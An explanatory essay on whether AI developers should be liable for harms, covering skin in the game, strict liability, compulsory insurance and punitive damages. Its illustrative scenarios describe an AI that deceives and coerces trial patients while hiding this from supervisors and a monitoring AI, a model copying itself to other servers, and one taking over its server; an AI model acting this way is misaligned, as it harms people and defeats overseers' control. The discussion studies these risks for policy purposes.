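# Skin in the Game as an Argument for AI Developer Liability

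## What skin in the game means and why it points to liability

A decision-maker has skin in the game when they are exposed to the losses, as well as the gains, from their decision. A fund manager who takes a bonus in good years and pays nothing back in bad ones does not have it. The idea is ancient, but Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about probability and risk, did the most to make it popular today, including through his 2018 book *Skin in the Game*. Legal scholars and legislators have since debated a version of it for artificial intelligence, in which the companies that build AI systems would pay for the harm those systems do. The best-known argument for this liability, by the law professor Gabriel Weil, overlaps with Taleb's but rests more on economics than on his ethics.

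### Taleb's principle

Taleb stated the principle most exactly in a paper he wrote with the philosopher Constantine Sandis before the book. *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (Taleb and Sandis, 2013) proposed that anyone whose action might harm others, even with a small probability, should have to bear some damage too. Tail events are the rare, extreme outcomes at the far ends of a probability distribution. The rule combines claims about fairness, deterrence and who stays in business, and each needs separate support.

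Taleb and Sandis's fairness argument is that it is immoral to expose others to great risk while accepting responsibility only if nothing goes wrong. They treat this as a constraint on all moral theories rather than deriving it from one, and find the same symmetry in "an eye for an eye", the Golden Rule and Kant. In a talk at Google about the book, Taleb (2019) said, "You should own your risks." Someone could accept this argument even if liability never changed anyone's conduct.

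The code of Hammurabi illustrates how a penalty can deter bad conduct. Some 3,800 years ago, it prescribed death for a builder whose house collapsed and killed its owner. A builder knows more about the house than the client or the inspector, and can most easily hide shoddy work in the foundations. But a builder who stands to lose as much as the owner has little reason to build badly. A financial penalty can serve the same purpose as the death penalty if it is large enough. Taleb and Sandis support this by pointing to the Talmud, whose rabbis read "an eye for an eye" figuratively.

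They also show mathematically why a good track record is no substitute for exposure. Suppose a manager takes a share s of each period's gain, pays nothing towards losses, and has to leave after the first loss. If a good period has probability p and brings an average gain of G, the manager can expect to earn about s × G × p/(1 − p) over the long run, regardless of the size of the loss. With a 10% share, the manager expects $900,000 from a strategy that gains $1 million in 90% of periods and loses $5 million in the rest, for an average profit of $400,000 a period. A strategy that gains $1 million in 99% of periods and loses $200 million in the remaining 1% loses about $1 million a period on average, yet the manager expects $9.9 million from it. The manager's best plan is therefore to make disasters rarer and bigger, and clients see only good results until one happens.

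Skin in the game also removes people who put others at risk. A reckless driver shares the road with the people he endangers, so he eventually crashes and stops killing others. A bad forecaster who bets his own money goes broke. This works even if no individual learns anything, since, as Taleb said at Google, systems learn by eliminating those who lack the needed trait. Of the three claims, this one applies least well to an AI catastrophe, because it depends on repeated failures that everyone else survives. If a developer's first serious failure is enormous, its removal from the market comes too late to prevent the harm.

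Taleb and Sandis acknowledge that even the deterrence claim has limits. They call the rule necessary but perhaps not sufficient, and in a footnote they cite research on chief executives who overconfidently invest too much of their own wealth in their companies and end up taking more risk. A developer who is certain that a model is safe would be a similar case, because the threat of a loss does little to deter someone who assigns it a probability of zero.

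In his 2018 book, Taleb prefers lawsuits to regulation as a way to impose this exposure. David Gordon quotes the passage in *Global Elites Have No Skin in the Game*, a review for the libertarian magazine The Austrian. Taleb sees two ways to protect citizens from large corporations. One is regulation, which he thinks restricts freedom and invites another kind of predation, by the state and its cronies. The other is skin in the game "in the form of legal liability, and the possibility of an efficient lawsuit". He credits judges in English-speaking countries with building the common law from the bottom up, by trial and error.

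That is a political preference backed by a reading of history, and it depends heavily on what "efficient" means. It is also in slight tension with the earlier paper, where Taleb and Sandis praised their rule for needing no state, because a buyer can refuse goods that the maker will not use. Such a bargain protects buyers but not a stranger whom the product injures, whose only recourse is a court.

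### From the principle to a lawsuit

Tort law lets an injured person sue another private party for a wrong other than breach of contract, such as a car crash or a botched operation. Under negligence, its most common standard, a defendant is liable only if the plaintiff proves that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability does not require that proof. Weil's Noema essay *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Whoever does either must pay for the injuries it causes, however careful they were. A plaintiff who wins receives compensatory damages, which cover the loss. A court may add punitive damages to punish or deter.

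People dispute which liability standard AI developers should face, but the case for any liability begins with the fact that AI development puts third parties at risk. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Weil explains that when a customer buys and uses an OpenAI product, somebody else may get hurt. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind accepted that the harm could be extreme when they signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

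The injured stranger takes no part in the sale, so the price doesn't include the risk to him. Economists call this kind of cost an externality, and it makes a product look cheaper than it is. Lawsuits can add the cost back, but only when the harm is concentrated. A pedestrian can sue the driver who hit him, but the millions who breathe that driver's exhaust can't sensibly sue over it, so Weil would use a tax instead. Some AI harms are spread out in the same way. Weil concedes in the essay that no one could bring a tort suit over AI-made misinformation or interference in an election, so the argument doesn't support liability for those harms.

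Weil and Taleb share the next premise, that whoever creates a risk knows the most about it. This puts the AI developer in the position of Hammurabi's builder. Weil told AXRP that the key advantage of liability is that the government need not know which steps would make a system safe, because the companies, which have most of the expertise, must find out. He adds that even the leading laboratories do not know how to build safe systems. This weakens the premise less than it might seem to, because the argument only needs developers to know more than regulators and victims do and to control the decision. Even without knowing how to make a system safe, they can delay its release. Weil wants a company that sees a one-in-a-million chance of extinction in a release to hold it back for six months if better tools for inspecting the model are on the way.

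If all of this holds, making developers pay for harm should improve their choices, since they would weigh other people's losses along with their own profit. Weil's standard is that a developer should be "as cautious as I would be if I owned the world". Liability also has a practical advantage when people disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. A regulator has to settle on an estimate of the risk before writing a rule, but liability lets each side act on its own estimate, because a company that thinks the risk is small should expect to pay little.

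### The $80 billion gap

A developer can expect to profit from a release even when the expected harm to the public exceeds that profit. Suppose a release has a 50% chance of earning its developer $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. The expected gain is $50 billion. If each of 8 billion lives is valued at $10 million, roughly the figure that Filan cites for US regulatory agencies, extinction costs $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of it has an expected cost of $80 billion. The release therefore loses $30 billion in expectation, but a developer who ignores the harm to others goes ahead anyway. A developer who had to bear the whole cost would wait until the risk fell below about 0.6 in a million.

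The sum counts only people now alive, while Weil would also count the loss of all future civilization. It also treats the developer's earnings as the whole benefit to society, which they are not. And it assumes that somebody knows the probability, which Taleb and Sandis would object to most. They warn that small calibration errors in a model can turn a supposed one-in-a-million chance into one in 50, which here would raise the expected loss from $80 billion to $1.6 quadrillion. Instead of putting a price on risks to a whole system, they favour keeping some people from ever taking certain decisions.

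Developers would also die in an extinction, and read literally, that counts as skin in the game, since Taleb and Sandis ask only for exposure to "some damage". Weil replies that fear of one's own death is a weaker deterrent than the law should provide against eight billion deaths. The same figures support him. At $10 million a life, a one-in-a-million chance of a chief executive's death is valued at $10. For a staff of 5,000, the total is $50,000, against an expected gain of $50 billion. Fear of death would stop most people from taking a 10% risk of extinction, but it would not deter a selfish person at small probabilities, even when the expected loss across eight billion lives is still vast. The economic argument therefore requires exposure that matches the harm, which is more than Taleb's wording requires.

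### When the developer cannot pay

No company could pay for a harm of that size, and the same problem arises with harms far smaller than extinction. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court would award. The economist Steven Shavell explained in a 1986 paper, *The Judgment Proof Problem*, that someone who can lose only what he owns will treat any larger harm as if it were no larger than his assets, and so will take too little care to prevent it.

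If a firm worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of causing a $1 trillion loss, the expected harm is $10 billion. The firm can lose no more than its $100 billion, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. A $3 billion precaution that eliminates the risk would leave society $7 billion better off, but the firm would turn it down because it would be spending $3 billion to save $1 billion. Only a firm worth at least $300 billion would accept.

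The firm has even less incentive to take precautions that shrink a disaster without preventing it. Cutting the possible loss from $1 trillion to $200 billion would be worth $8 billion to everyone else but nothing to the firm, which goes bankrupt either way. As Weil points out in the essay, a company has no financial reason to care how much more harm it does past the point of bankruptcy.

Weil groups insolvency with two other situations in which nobody can collect, but they fail for different reasons:

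- **Insolvency.** The court works and the victims can sue, but the money runs out. Weil's example is an AI system that kills a million people. At $10 million a life that is $10 trillion, a hundred times the value of the firm above. Victims may still recover a fraction, and more assets or an insurance policy would raise it.
- **Collapse of the courts.** Survivors have claims, and the developer may even have funds, but the catastrophe has left no working legal system to order payment. A richer developer would make no difference.
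- **Extinction.** No plaintiff, defendant or judge remains. Of the $80 billion in the earlier example, a rule that charges only for harm already done would collect nothing.

The simple version of the argument is seriously limited because making developers pay for harm after the fact works for accidents a company can survive, but works less well as accidents approach the size that most worries people about AI. Weil accepts this and proposes charging developers earlier, through punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals the danger of a larger one.

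### Who pays, and for how much

If a solvent developer loses in court, the company pays, so its shareholders bear the loss. The executive who approved the release may keep all the salary and bonuses from the years before.

Taleb complained that people in finance keep their gains while others bear their losses. His usual example is Robert Rubin, who by Taleb's account received $120 million over ten years at Citibank and returned none of it after the crash of 2008, when the public covered the losses. Taleb and Sandis insist that corporate managers are not entrepreneurs, because they share in gains and never receive a negative bonus. For banks, Taleb wanted a rule of the sea, which Project Syndicate's *The captain of risk analysis* quotes: "The captain goes down with the ship; every captain and every ship." A book review in Mises Wire takes this to mean that lawmakers could have made bankers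 personally responsible, for instance by fining Rubin.

Company liability therefore gives Taleb less than he asks for. It may still be enough for Weil, who needs the company's decisions to change, no matter who bears the loss. Shareholders who fear a large judgment can demand caution from the board, and founders with most of their wealth in company stock feel the loss directly. But shareholder pressure is indirect, and shareholders know much less about a model than the people who train it, just as the client knows less than the builder. Shareholders also have limited liability, so none of them can lose more than the value of their shares. Contracts that claw back bonuses after an accident, or criminal penalties, would come closer to the personal risk that Taleb's captain bears.

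Liability could also make developers too careful. Weil responds in the essay that if the benefits of faster AI development exceed the risks, developers and their customers, who would pay higher prices, should be willing to continue at about the same pace. This holds only if the developer can collect most of the benefit. Suppose a release would bring the public $60 billion in benefits and $30 billion in expected harm, and the developer could earn $20 billion from it. Society would gain a net $30 billion, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $10 billion, so it would shelve the product.

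Weil grants a version of this objection for safety research, which helps every company and so earns little for the one that does it. He suggests prizes and subsidies, which would also suit useful products whose makers cannot charge for all the good they do. Excusing these companies from paying for harm would work less well, because the reward would grow with the product's danger rather than its usefulness. The objection also applies only to the decision whether to release a system. Once a company has decided to release it, a $1 billion safeguard that prevents $5 billion of expected harm is worth buying no matter who gets the system's benefits, and a company that must pay for the harm, and can afford to, will buy it.

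## Strict liability and compulsory insurance

### What negligence misses

Negligence law already makes careless AI developers pay for the harm they cause. To win, a plaintiff must name a reasonable precaution the developer failed to take and prove it would have prevented the injury. But courts hardly ever count declining to build or release a model as a precaution. Weil compares the developer to someone who runs over a pedestrian in an SUV. A court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk to everyone else. Similarly, OpenAI is unlikely to be liable if it runs all the standard tests on a model and a criminal then gets round the safeguards to operate a huge scam. Weil thinks this is probably true even if OpenAI's engineers knew the safeguards were weak.

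Suppose a developer has taken all reasonable care, and its new model still has a 1% chance of causing a $2 billion loss. Better testing tools would remove the danger in six months, but releasing now earns an extra $15 million. The expected harm is $20 million, so the public would be better off if the developer waited. The developer releases under a negligence rule, because it took reasonable care and expects to pay nothing. Strict liability would lead it to wait, since it would expect to pay $20 million for a gain of $15 million. It would wait only if the delay cut the risk by more than 0.75 percentage points, because a smaller cut would save it less than the $15 million it gave up.

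In theory, a court could reach the same result through negligence. Under Judge Learned Hand's formula, people are careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent, and a six-month delay is such a precaution here. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) points out that courts in practice mostly compare a defendant with the best practices of the industry. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) adds that a court can find a whole industry too lax, but would not expect a developer to use cutting-edge research that few others have adopted. This is a low standard in a field where nobody yet knows how to make the most capable systems safe.

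### Is frontier AI abnormally dangerous?

US courts impose strict liability for an activity if it is uncommon and creates large risks for others even when the people doing it are careful. The liability covers only foreseeable harm that results from the activity's inherent danger. Judges decide which activities qualify, and Weil wants them to include training and releasing frontier models.

These activities are certainly uncommon, because only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, even though many people use AI models. Whether a large risk remains after reasonable care depends on the model. Weil quotes a 2024 letter in which Anthropic called AI safety "a nascent field where best practices are the subject of original scientific research". A developer can follow those practices and still release a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or shut down a city's power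 grid. A model that can do little more than draft emails would not qualify, even if it often made mistakes.

The case for including training is weaker, because a model that stays inside the company has fewer ways to hurt outsiders. It could still do so, as in Trout's example of a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The test therefore best fits the release of the most dangerous models, and fits training only when the model could plausibly do serious harm from inside the laboratory.

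Critics of strict liability think the comparison with explosives and wild animals is weak. People had seen those dangers firsthand before judges made rules about them, and nobody disputed that they were real. Experts still disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Unlike dynamite, AI also acts with some autonomy, and it could benefit many people outside the company that builds it.

Autonomy is a poor reason to reject strict liability, since care does less to make a system safe when it acts by itself. The disagreement among experts matters more. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance of an AI-caused extinction-level event. That forecast is about AI as a whole, but a judge needs evidence about a particular model. A judge could reasonably refuse to call all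 frontier AI abnormally dangerous but apply the label to a model shown to be capable of helping to cause mass harm. However, a developer might then avoid running the tests that would reveal this capability.

### Engineers, public benefits and secrecy

Choi wants the law to focus on the people who build AI. In Choi's view, rules about dangerous systems let engineers distance themselves from the harm they cause. Choi leans towards the standard that courts apply to doctors, who are liable when they depart from an established custom of their profession. Experts would have to testify about what developers normally do, and any developer who fell below every accepted practice would be liable.

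Choi also argues that strict liability works best when the developer knows how to prevent harm at a reasonable cost. Otherwise the rule is only a penalty, though a penalty can still make it profitable to hold the model back. Choi accepts that people who think AI isn't ready for public release should prefer strict liability. A company that must pay for every accident also has good reason to watch its own engineers. The public would still lose out, because a court that doesn't examine whether the engineers were careful does little to establish what careful engineering is.

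*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) defends negligence partly because it takes more account of a risky activity's benefits to others. Negligence would therefore be better for useful products that strict liability might keep off the market. Ramakrishnan would also make negligence easier to prove. If a model behaves much like a person committing a crime, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. This would help many victims, but it would not close the gap in the $2 billion example, where the developer could show the jury that it had taken all reasonable care.

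Ramakrishnan's most worrying objection applies to every kind of tort liability. Developers who fear lawsuits have a reason not to investigate or disclose the risks of their models, yet society depends heavily on them to do both. Negligence may discourage investigation more than strict liability does. A memo that describes a danger helps a plaintiff prove that the company ignored it, so negligence is harder to prove against a company that never looked. Under strict liability the company pays whether it looked or not, and finding a flaw before release could save it a lot of money.

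Disclosure is harder to defend, because under either rule published findings can help a plaintiff prove that the model caused the injury. Ramakrishnan proposes regulation that would let officials or independent experts check that developers are investigating and reducing risks. Supporters of strict liability could accept this too, since it would fix a problem that strict liability does not.

### Insurance as a second opinion

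Strict liability does not help much when the developer can't pay. The simplest remedy is to make developers buy insurance. The law would have to compel this because a company with $1 billion has no selfish reason to insure itself against a $10 billion judgment. Weil told AXRP that a regulator could estimate the worst harm a model might do and require that much liability insurance before release. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, a summary of a talk by Weil, describes insurance requirements that grow with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities.

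Compulsory insurance makes the developer pay for a possible future loss before the release, at a price set by an insurer who may be less optimistic than the developer. Suppose a developer sees a one-in-100,000 chance of a $10 billion loss, which is an expected loss of $100,000. An insurer puts the chance at one in 1,000, so it charges at least $10 million. If the release is worth $5 million, the developer would go ahead on its own estimate but would lose money at the insurer's price. It has to make the model safer, wait, or persuade the insurer that the risk is smaller.

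This second opinion is especially useful in a race, because the developer who moves fastest may well be the one who most underrates the danger. But insurance can also make a company less careful, because somebody else pays for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers limit it by inspecting their customers, making them bear part of each loss, and charging risky ones more. Weil would go further and have the policy pay only after the developer's own assets had run out.

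### The nuclear model

The United States has capped the liability of nuclear plant operators since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, and it requires them to carry insurance. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposed a similar system for frontier AI. It would apply to events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Developers would have to carry insurance, and their liability would be strict, capped, and exclusive, meaning that victims could not sue anyone else.

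Trout defends the cap by arguing that a company's liability already stops at bankruptcy. With a $20 billion cap and full insurance, a company worth $5 billion would pay premiums for losses up to four times what it could cover itself. Without a cap, premiums could be too high for anyone to pay. Trout also doubts that a cap far above about $200 billion would make developers any more careful.

Weil rejects the cap for AI. A cap makes sense if the main aim is to compensate victims, but much less sense if the aim is to prevent catastrophes. The government could also rely on safety rules for nuclear plants because engineers knew how to run the plants safely, and no comparable rules exist for frontier AI. A cap also recreates the problem of bankruptcy at a higher amount, since a developer gains nothing by reducing the damage from a disaster if the damage would still exceed the cap.

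Weil and Trout also disagree about whom victims should be able to sue. Suppose company A trains a model, B adapts it for a particular job, and C sells the result. Weil would let an injured person sue all three. Strict liability would apply to each company whose own work was abnormally dangerous, and negligence to the others. In most states the victim could collect the full sum from any company found liable, which could then seek contributions from the others found liable. Under Trout's system only A would be liable.

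Exclusive liability reduces litigation and lets insurers commit all their capacity to one company instead of holding money ready for claims against three. It works best when only A could have prevented the harm. Trout expects such cases to become more common as models become more autonomous. It works badly if B removes A's safeguards, because B pays nothing for the danger it added. And if A's cover is too small, the victim can't recover the rest from B or C.

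### When insurers reduce harm

In December 2025 Trout, who works for an AI insurer, asked when insurance makes accidents less likely or less severe than liability alone would. Something must first cause companies to take too little care. Insurers must then find it worthwhile to correct this, and the correction must outweigh the moral hazard that their policies create. Trout expects the best results when insurers specialise, have a few large customers and cover rare disasters that injure outsiders. Strict liability also helps, because under negligence an insurer can save money by helping its customer hide evidence of carelessness. Hiding that evidence is less useful when liability does not depend on carelessness.

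The record in other industries roughly fits this:

- **Nuclear power.** American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums to what it finds. It was already insuring operators before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. After the accident the operators formed a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. Its members must join an industry body that inspects plants and once helped to force out a plant owner's chief executive.
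- **Cars.** Insurers jointly paid for research on crash safety. In one study, American drivers who let an insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30% safer. Another study found strong evidence of moral hazard from car insurance.
- **Pollution.** Insurance seems to reduce large accidents such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but has sometimes made small, frequent pollution worse.
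- **Cybersecurity.** Some insurers require basic protections such as a second login step. Others have hired lawyers who kept damaging information about a breach out of sight.

Nuclear power is the closest match for the system Trout wants, but it also had strict government regulators who could revoke licences, so it is hard to tell how much of the industry's safety came from insurance.

Frontier AI meets some of Trout's conditions, since it has a few large developers and its potential disasters would hurt outsiders. But insurers have almost no past losses from which to set a price, and no settled law from which to predict what a court would award. Trout found that insurers can price a danger they know about even when they are unsure how likely it is. They do much worse with dangers they have not imagined, as they learned from the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001.

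Trout therefore expects a loosely written insurance requirement to achieve little. The biggest companies would insure themselves through subsidiaries, while other insurers would exclude catastrophes and wait for data on small claims. Trout would instead require only the few leading developers to buy at least about $2 billion of cover each for a list of specific catastrophes. The law would ban self-insurance through subsidiaries and push the developers to form a mutual insurer. If they refused, the government could force insurers to offer the cover jointly.

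Trout was surprised to find that inability to pay was not the main reason for carelessness, and now puts more weight on the race for market share, founders' overconfidence and safety research that rivals can copy. In mid-2025 Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so they could survive a $20 billion judgment, though many start-ups could not. Trout chose $20 billion because it is about the most that a company can insure. Even these four companies could struggle to pay for a $1 trillion disaster, and $20 billion of insurance would add little to their own assets.

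### How much cover exists

According to Trout, a single policy can provide coverage in the low billions of dollars, and a company that combines several can get at most $20 billion. In 2024, Weil put the limit near $10 billion. At $10 million per life, $20 billion would compensate for 2,000 deaths.

Those sums come from industries such as aviation, and AI developers can't count on similar amounts. In late 2025 insurance brokers still expected ordinary business policies to pay for most of the AI losses seen so far, such as losses from false answers or copyright violations. But few policies mentioned AI, and insurers had begun to exclude it. Verisk, which supplies standard wording to insurers, was preparing exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Nearly all existing policies also exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure.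 New products from Munich Re and several start-ups cover only small and medium accidents that harm customers.

Even if the law required developers to carry insurance, insurers might not sell enough of it. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few to sell policies of several hundred million dollars. Premiums would be about 6% to 10% of the amount covered, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber policies. A $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million. Trout thinks the market would probably fail for cover much above $500 million unless the government stepped in.

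### Making rivals share the loss

If one frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, Friedman would require the others to cover the rest. US states already do something similar when an insurance company fails. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, which a formula could estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

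If a catastrophe costs $300 billion and the company responsible can pay only $100 billion, three rivals might owe the remaining $200 billion, split into shares of $100 billion, $60 billion and $40 billion. If everyone had known beforehand that the chance of this was 1%, the rivals' expected losses would have been $1 billion, $600 million and $400 million. A $1.5 billion safety tool that removed the risk would be worth buying only if they shared the price. Friedman therefore expects companies to make safety agreements, share tools and monitor one another, and suggests exempting this cooperation from competition law.

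A developer might take more risks if its rivals pay for part of the damage. Friedman's main safeguard is to make the responsible company spend everything it has before the others pay anything, so that it stands to lose as much as it would today. Friedman would consider exceptions, for instance if bankruptcy would destroy a company on the verge of an important safety discovery, but the company might then have to repay its rivals over time. Friedman sees an advantage in any recklessness that remains, because it gives the other companies more reason to stop it. But they may not be able to, since competitors guard their models closely and no developer can order another to delay a release.

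The formula is also a problem because computing power, model size and revenue measure how big a developer is, so one that halved its risk through better safeguards might owe as much as before. A large enough bill could also bankrupt the rivals. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, while the four large companies in Trout's comparison had combined net assets of less than $4 trillion in mid-2025.

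## Punitive damages for risks that nobody can insure

Nobody could collect full damages after the worst disasters, so the main proposal of *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) is to make developers pay for the risk of one while a court still exists to order payment. After a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, the victims would get compensatory damages for their own losses, and the developer would also pay punitive damages for the catastrophe it had risked.

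Weil's usual example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. When it can't recruit enough patients honestly, it doesn't tell its human supervisors. It deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from the supervisors and from a less capable AI system that monitors it. Some patients fall badly ill and sue. The people who deployed the system are lucky to find out this way, because its only goal may have been to finish this one trial. A system with broader goals might have hidden its behaviour until it could do far more damage, and the deployers probably couldn't have known beforehand which kind they had.

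*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives a numerical example. An AI system causes 100 patients $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in all. The court finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. That risk had an expected cost of $2 billion, so each patient would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as $100,000 in compensation.

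An example from Ramakrishnan shows what punitive damages could add to strict liability. A developer worth less than $1 trillion can choose between a release with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage and a more profitable one with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. Strict liability alone gives it no reason to choose the safer release, since the damage would bankrupt it either way. Ramakrishnan treats this as a reason to prefer negligence, under which a careful developer has some chance of keeping its assets. Weil's punitive damages would also distinguish the two releases, since the expected harm is $10 billion for one and $50 billion for the other. A developer worth several hundred billion dollars could pay either sum.

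### Dividing the bill

The patients in the drug trial share the bill equally because they all suffered the same harm. For other cases, Weil's post *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each plaintiff's award:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

- **S** is the plaintiff's punitive damages.
- **N** is the expected harm from uninsurable risks, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the developer trained or released the system.
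- **CP** is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- **CT** is the total harm from the system for which courts can order compensation.
- **EP** is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury.
- **EA** is the average of that elasticity across all the harms in CT.

Elasticity measures how much precautions against a small harm also reduce the uninsurable risk. If the precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the uninsurable risk, the elasticity is 1. If they cut the uninsurable risk by only 10%, the elasticity is 10% divided by 50%, or 0.2. It would probably be high when the system deceived a patient, because making the system honest should also make it less likely to do something much worse. It would be low when a patient received the wrong dose because of a typing error.

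N includes every harm too large to insure. Weil told AXRP that courts should start with a low threshold for what counts as uninsurable and let developers prove that they can buy more cover. If a company could get a $100 billion policy, compensatory damages would cover harms below that sum, and only the risk of larger ones would count towards N. If each life is valued at $10 million, a one-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people adds $1 billion to N, and a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction adds $80 billion.

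Suppose N is $80 billion, one plaintiff has lost $2 million out of a total of $200 million, and the elasticity for this injury is 0.3, or 1.5 times the average of 0.2. The award is $80 billion × 0.01 × 1.5 = $1.2 billion, which is 600 times the plaintiff's loss. A plaintiff with an injury of average elasticity would get 400 times the loss. If EA is weighted by the size of each loss, all the awards add up to exactly $80 billion.

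Weil wants the total to depend on N alone. A developer that makes small accidents less harmful without making a catastrophe less likely would pay less compensation but should expect the same punitive damages. Making a catastrophe less likely would reduce those damages, even if the small accidents continued.

### If the smaller harm might not happen

Whether the formula achieves this depends on what CT means. Weil's post defines it as the total *expected* compensable harm, but later treats it as the harm the system has *actually* done. The two are equal if the smaller harm was certain to happen, but very different if it had only a 10% chance.

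If CT is the $200 million of harm actually done, the awards total $80 billion if the accident happens. The chance of that is 10%, so before the release the developer expects to pay only $8 billion. If CT is the harm expected beforehand, it is 10% of $200 million, or $20 million, which makes every award ten times larger. The plaintiff who lost $2 million then gets $12 billion, and the awards total $800 billion. The developer's expected payment is 10% of that, or $80 billion, which equals N.

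Weil says he wants developers to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause, so CT has to be the harm expected beforehand. But in his drug-trial example, he divides the $2 billion among the patients without accounting for how likely their injuries were. Unless those injuries were certain, the developer pays too little.

Either bill could bankrupt the developer, which is the judgment-proof problem again. A company worth $50 billion could pay neither $80 billion nor $800 billion, and a company worth $500 billion could pay only the $80 billion. The table shows the punitive damages that a developer worth $500 billion would expect to pay when N is $80 billion.

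| Chance of the smaller harm | Total awards if CT is harm done | Expected payment | Total awards if CT is harm expected beforehand | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $80 billion | $80 billion | $80 billion | $80 billion |
| 50% | $80 billion | $40 billion | $160 billion | $80 billion |
| 10% | $80 billion | $8 billion | $800 billion | $50 billion |
| 1% | $80 billion | $0.8 billion | $8 trillion | $5 billion |

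Even with the better definition of CT, this developer faces the full cost of its risk only if the chance of the smaller harm is at least 16% (N divided by the developer's assets). For the $2 billion risk in the drug trial, 0.4% would be enough. The proposal therefore works much better for moderate risks than for the extreme ones that motivate it. Weil accepts that some awards would be too big to collect, such as those for a system that had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe.

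### What courts allow now

The Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of US law that Ramakrishnan quotes, reserves punitive damages for outrageous conduct that shows an evil motive or "reckless indifference to the rights of others". Weil thinks plaintiffs could rarely prove this about an AI developer. Ramakrishnan is less doubtful, and suggests that a company would invite punitive damages if it defended a release by arguing that it had no way to reduce the danger.

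Weil would drop the requirement, because compensatory damages can deter too little even when nobody was malicious. Shavell and another law-and-economics scholar, A. Mitchell Polinsky, had already argued that punitive damages should make up for the times when a wrongdoer escapes paying. If only one victim in ten sues, a defendant that pays that victim ten times the harm has the right incentive. The same reasoning supports larger awards when an accident had only a 10% chance of happening. But courts didn't follow Polinsky and Shavell, and Weil said on AXRP that he doesn't expect them to follow him either. He has more hope for legislatures, which can override judge-made rules and announce the change before the first accident.

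A statute would still have to satisfy the US Constitution. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), a couple won $1 million in compensatory damages and $145 million in punitive damages from a car insurer that had refused in bad faith to settle a claim against them. The Supreme Court struck down the punitive award as excessive under the Due Process Clause (Sharkey, 2003, *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages*). That award was 145 times the couple's compensation. The punitive award would be 200 times compensation for the patients in Weil's drug trial and 600 times for the plaintiff with the $2 million loss.

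Weil notes that some precedents support high multiples, and he thinks a statute could give companies the fair warning that due process requires. But the Court also required punishment to be proportionate to the plaintiff's harm, and fair warning would not reduce a multiple of 600. Sharkey reads the decision mainly as a limit on punishing a company for what it does in other states. That reading is also a problem for Weil, because almost everyone at risk from extinction lives outside any given state. A state of 40 million people has 0.5% of the world's population, so counting only its own residents would cut N from $80 billion to $400 million.

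### Paying part of the award to the public

A plaintiff who lost $2 million has no obvious claim to $1.2 billion, and Weil suggests putting part of such awards into an AI safety fund. When Sharkey wrote in 2003, eight states already sent a share of punitive damages to public funds. In Iowa, the jury must say whether the defendant's conduct was aimed specifically at the plaintiff. If it wasn't, the plaintiff keeps at most 25%, and the rest goes to a fund that pays for things like legal help for poor people. One meat-packing worker sued his employer after the company nurse implied he was faking an injury. He kept $500,000 of a $2 million award. Under the same split, Weil's plaintiff would keep $300 million and the fund would get $900 million, before lawyers' fees.

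This changes who receives the money but not how much the developer pays, so it shouldn't weaken deterrence as long as victims still have good reason to sue, and $300 million would be a good reason. The administration may need improvement, since the people running Iowa's fund sometimes learned of court awards to it from newspapers or television.

Sharkey would go further and create "societal damages", which compensate people whom the defendant hurt but who are not in court. Courts might then worry less about excessive punishment, because this part of the award would no longer be punishment. But the idea would be hard to extend to N, because Sharkey wants to compensate real losses, and N is the expected cost of a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

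### Too few warning shots

The proposal depends on warning shots, which are limited accidents that reveal a danger of much greater harm. Filan objected on AXRP that a very capable AI might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil thinks there would be cases in between. A system might scam people online to gather resources, and even take over the server it runs on, before someone shuts it down. Another might have goals so narrow that it doesn't care about being caught. Weil also points out that for the threat of punitive damages to work, developers only have to *expect* such accidents. If the threat worked perfectly, nobody would have to pay.

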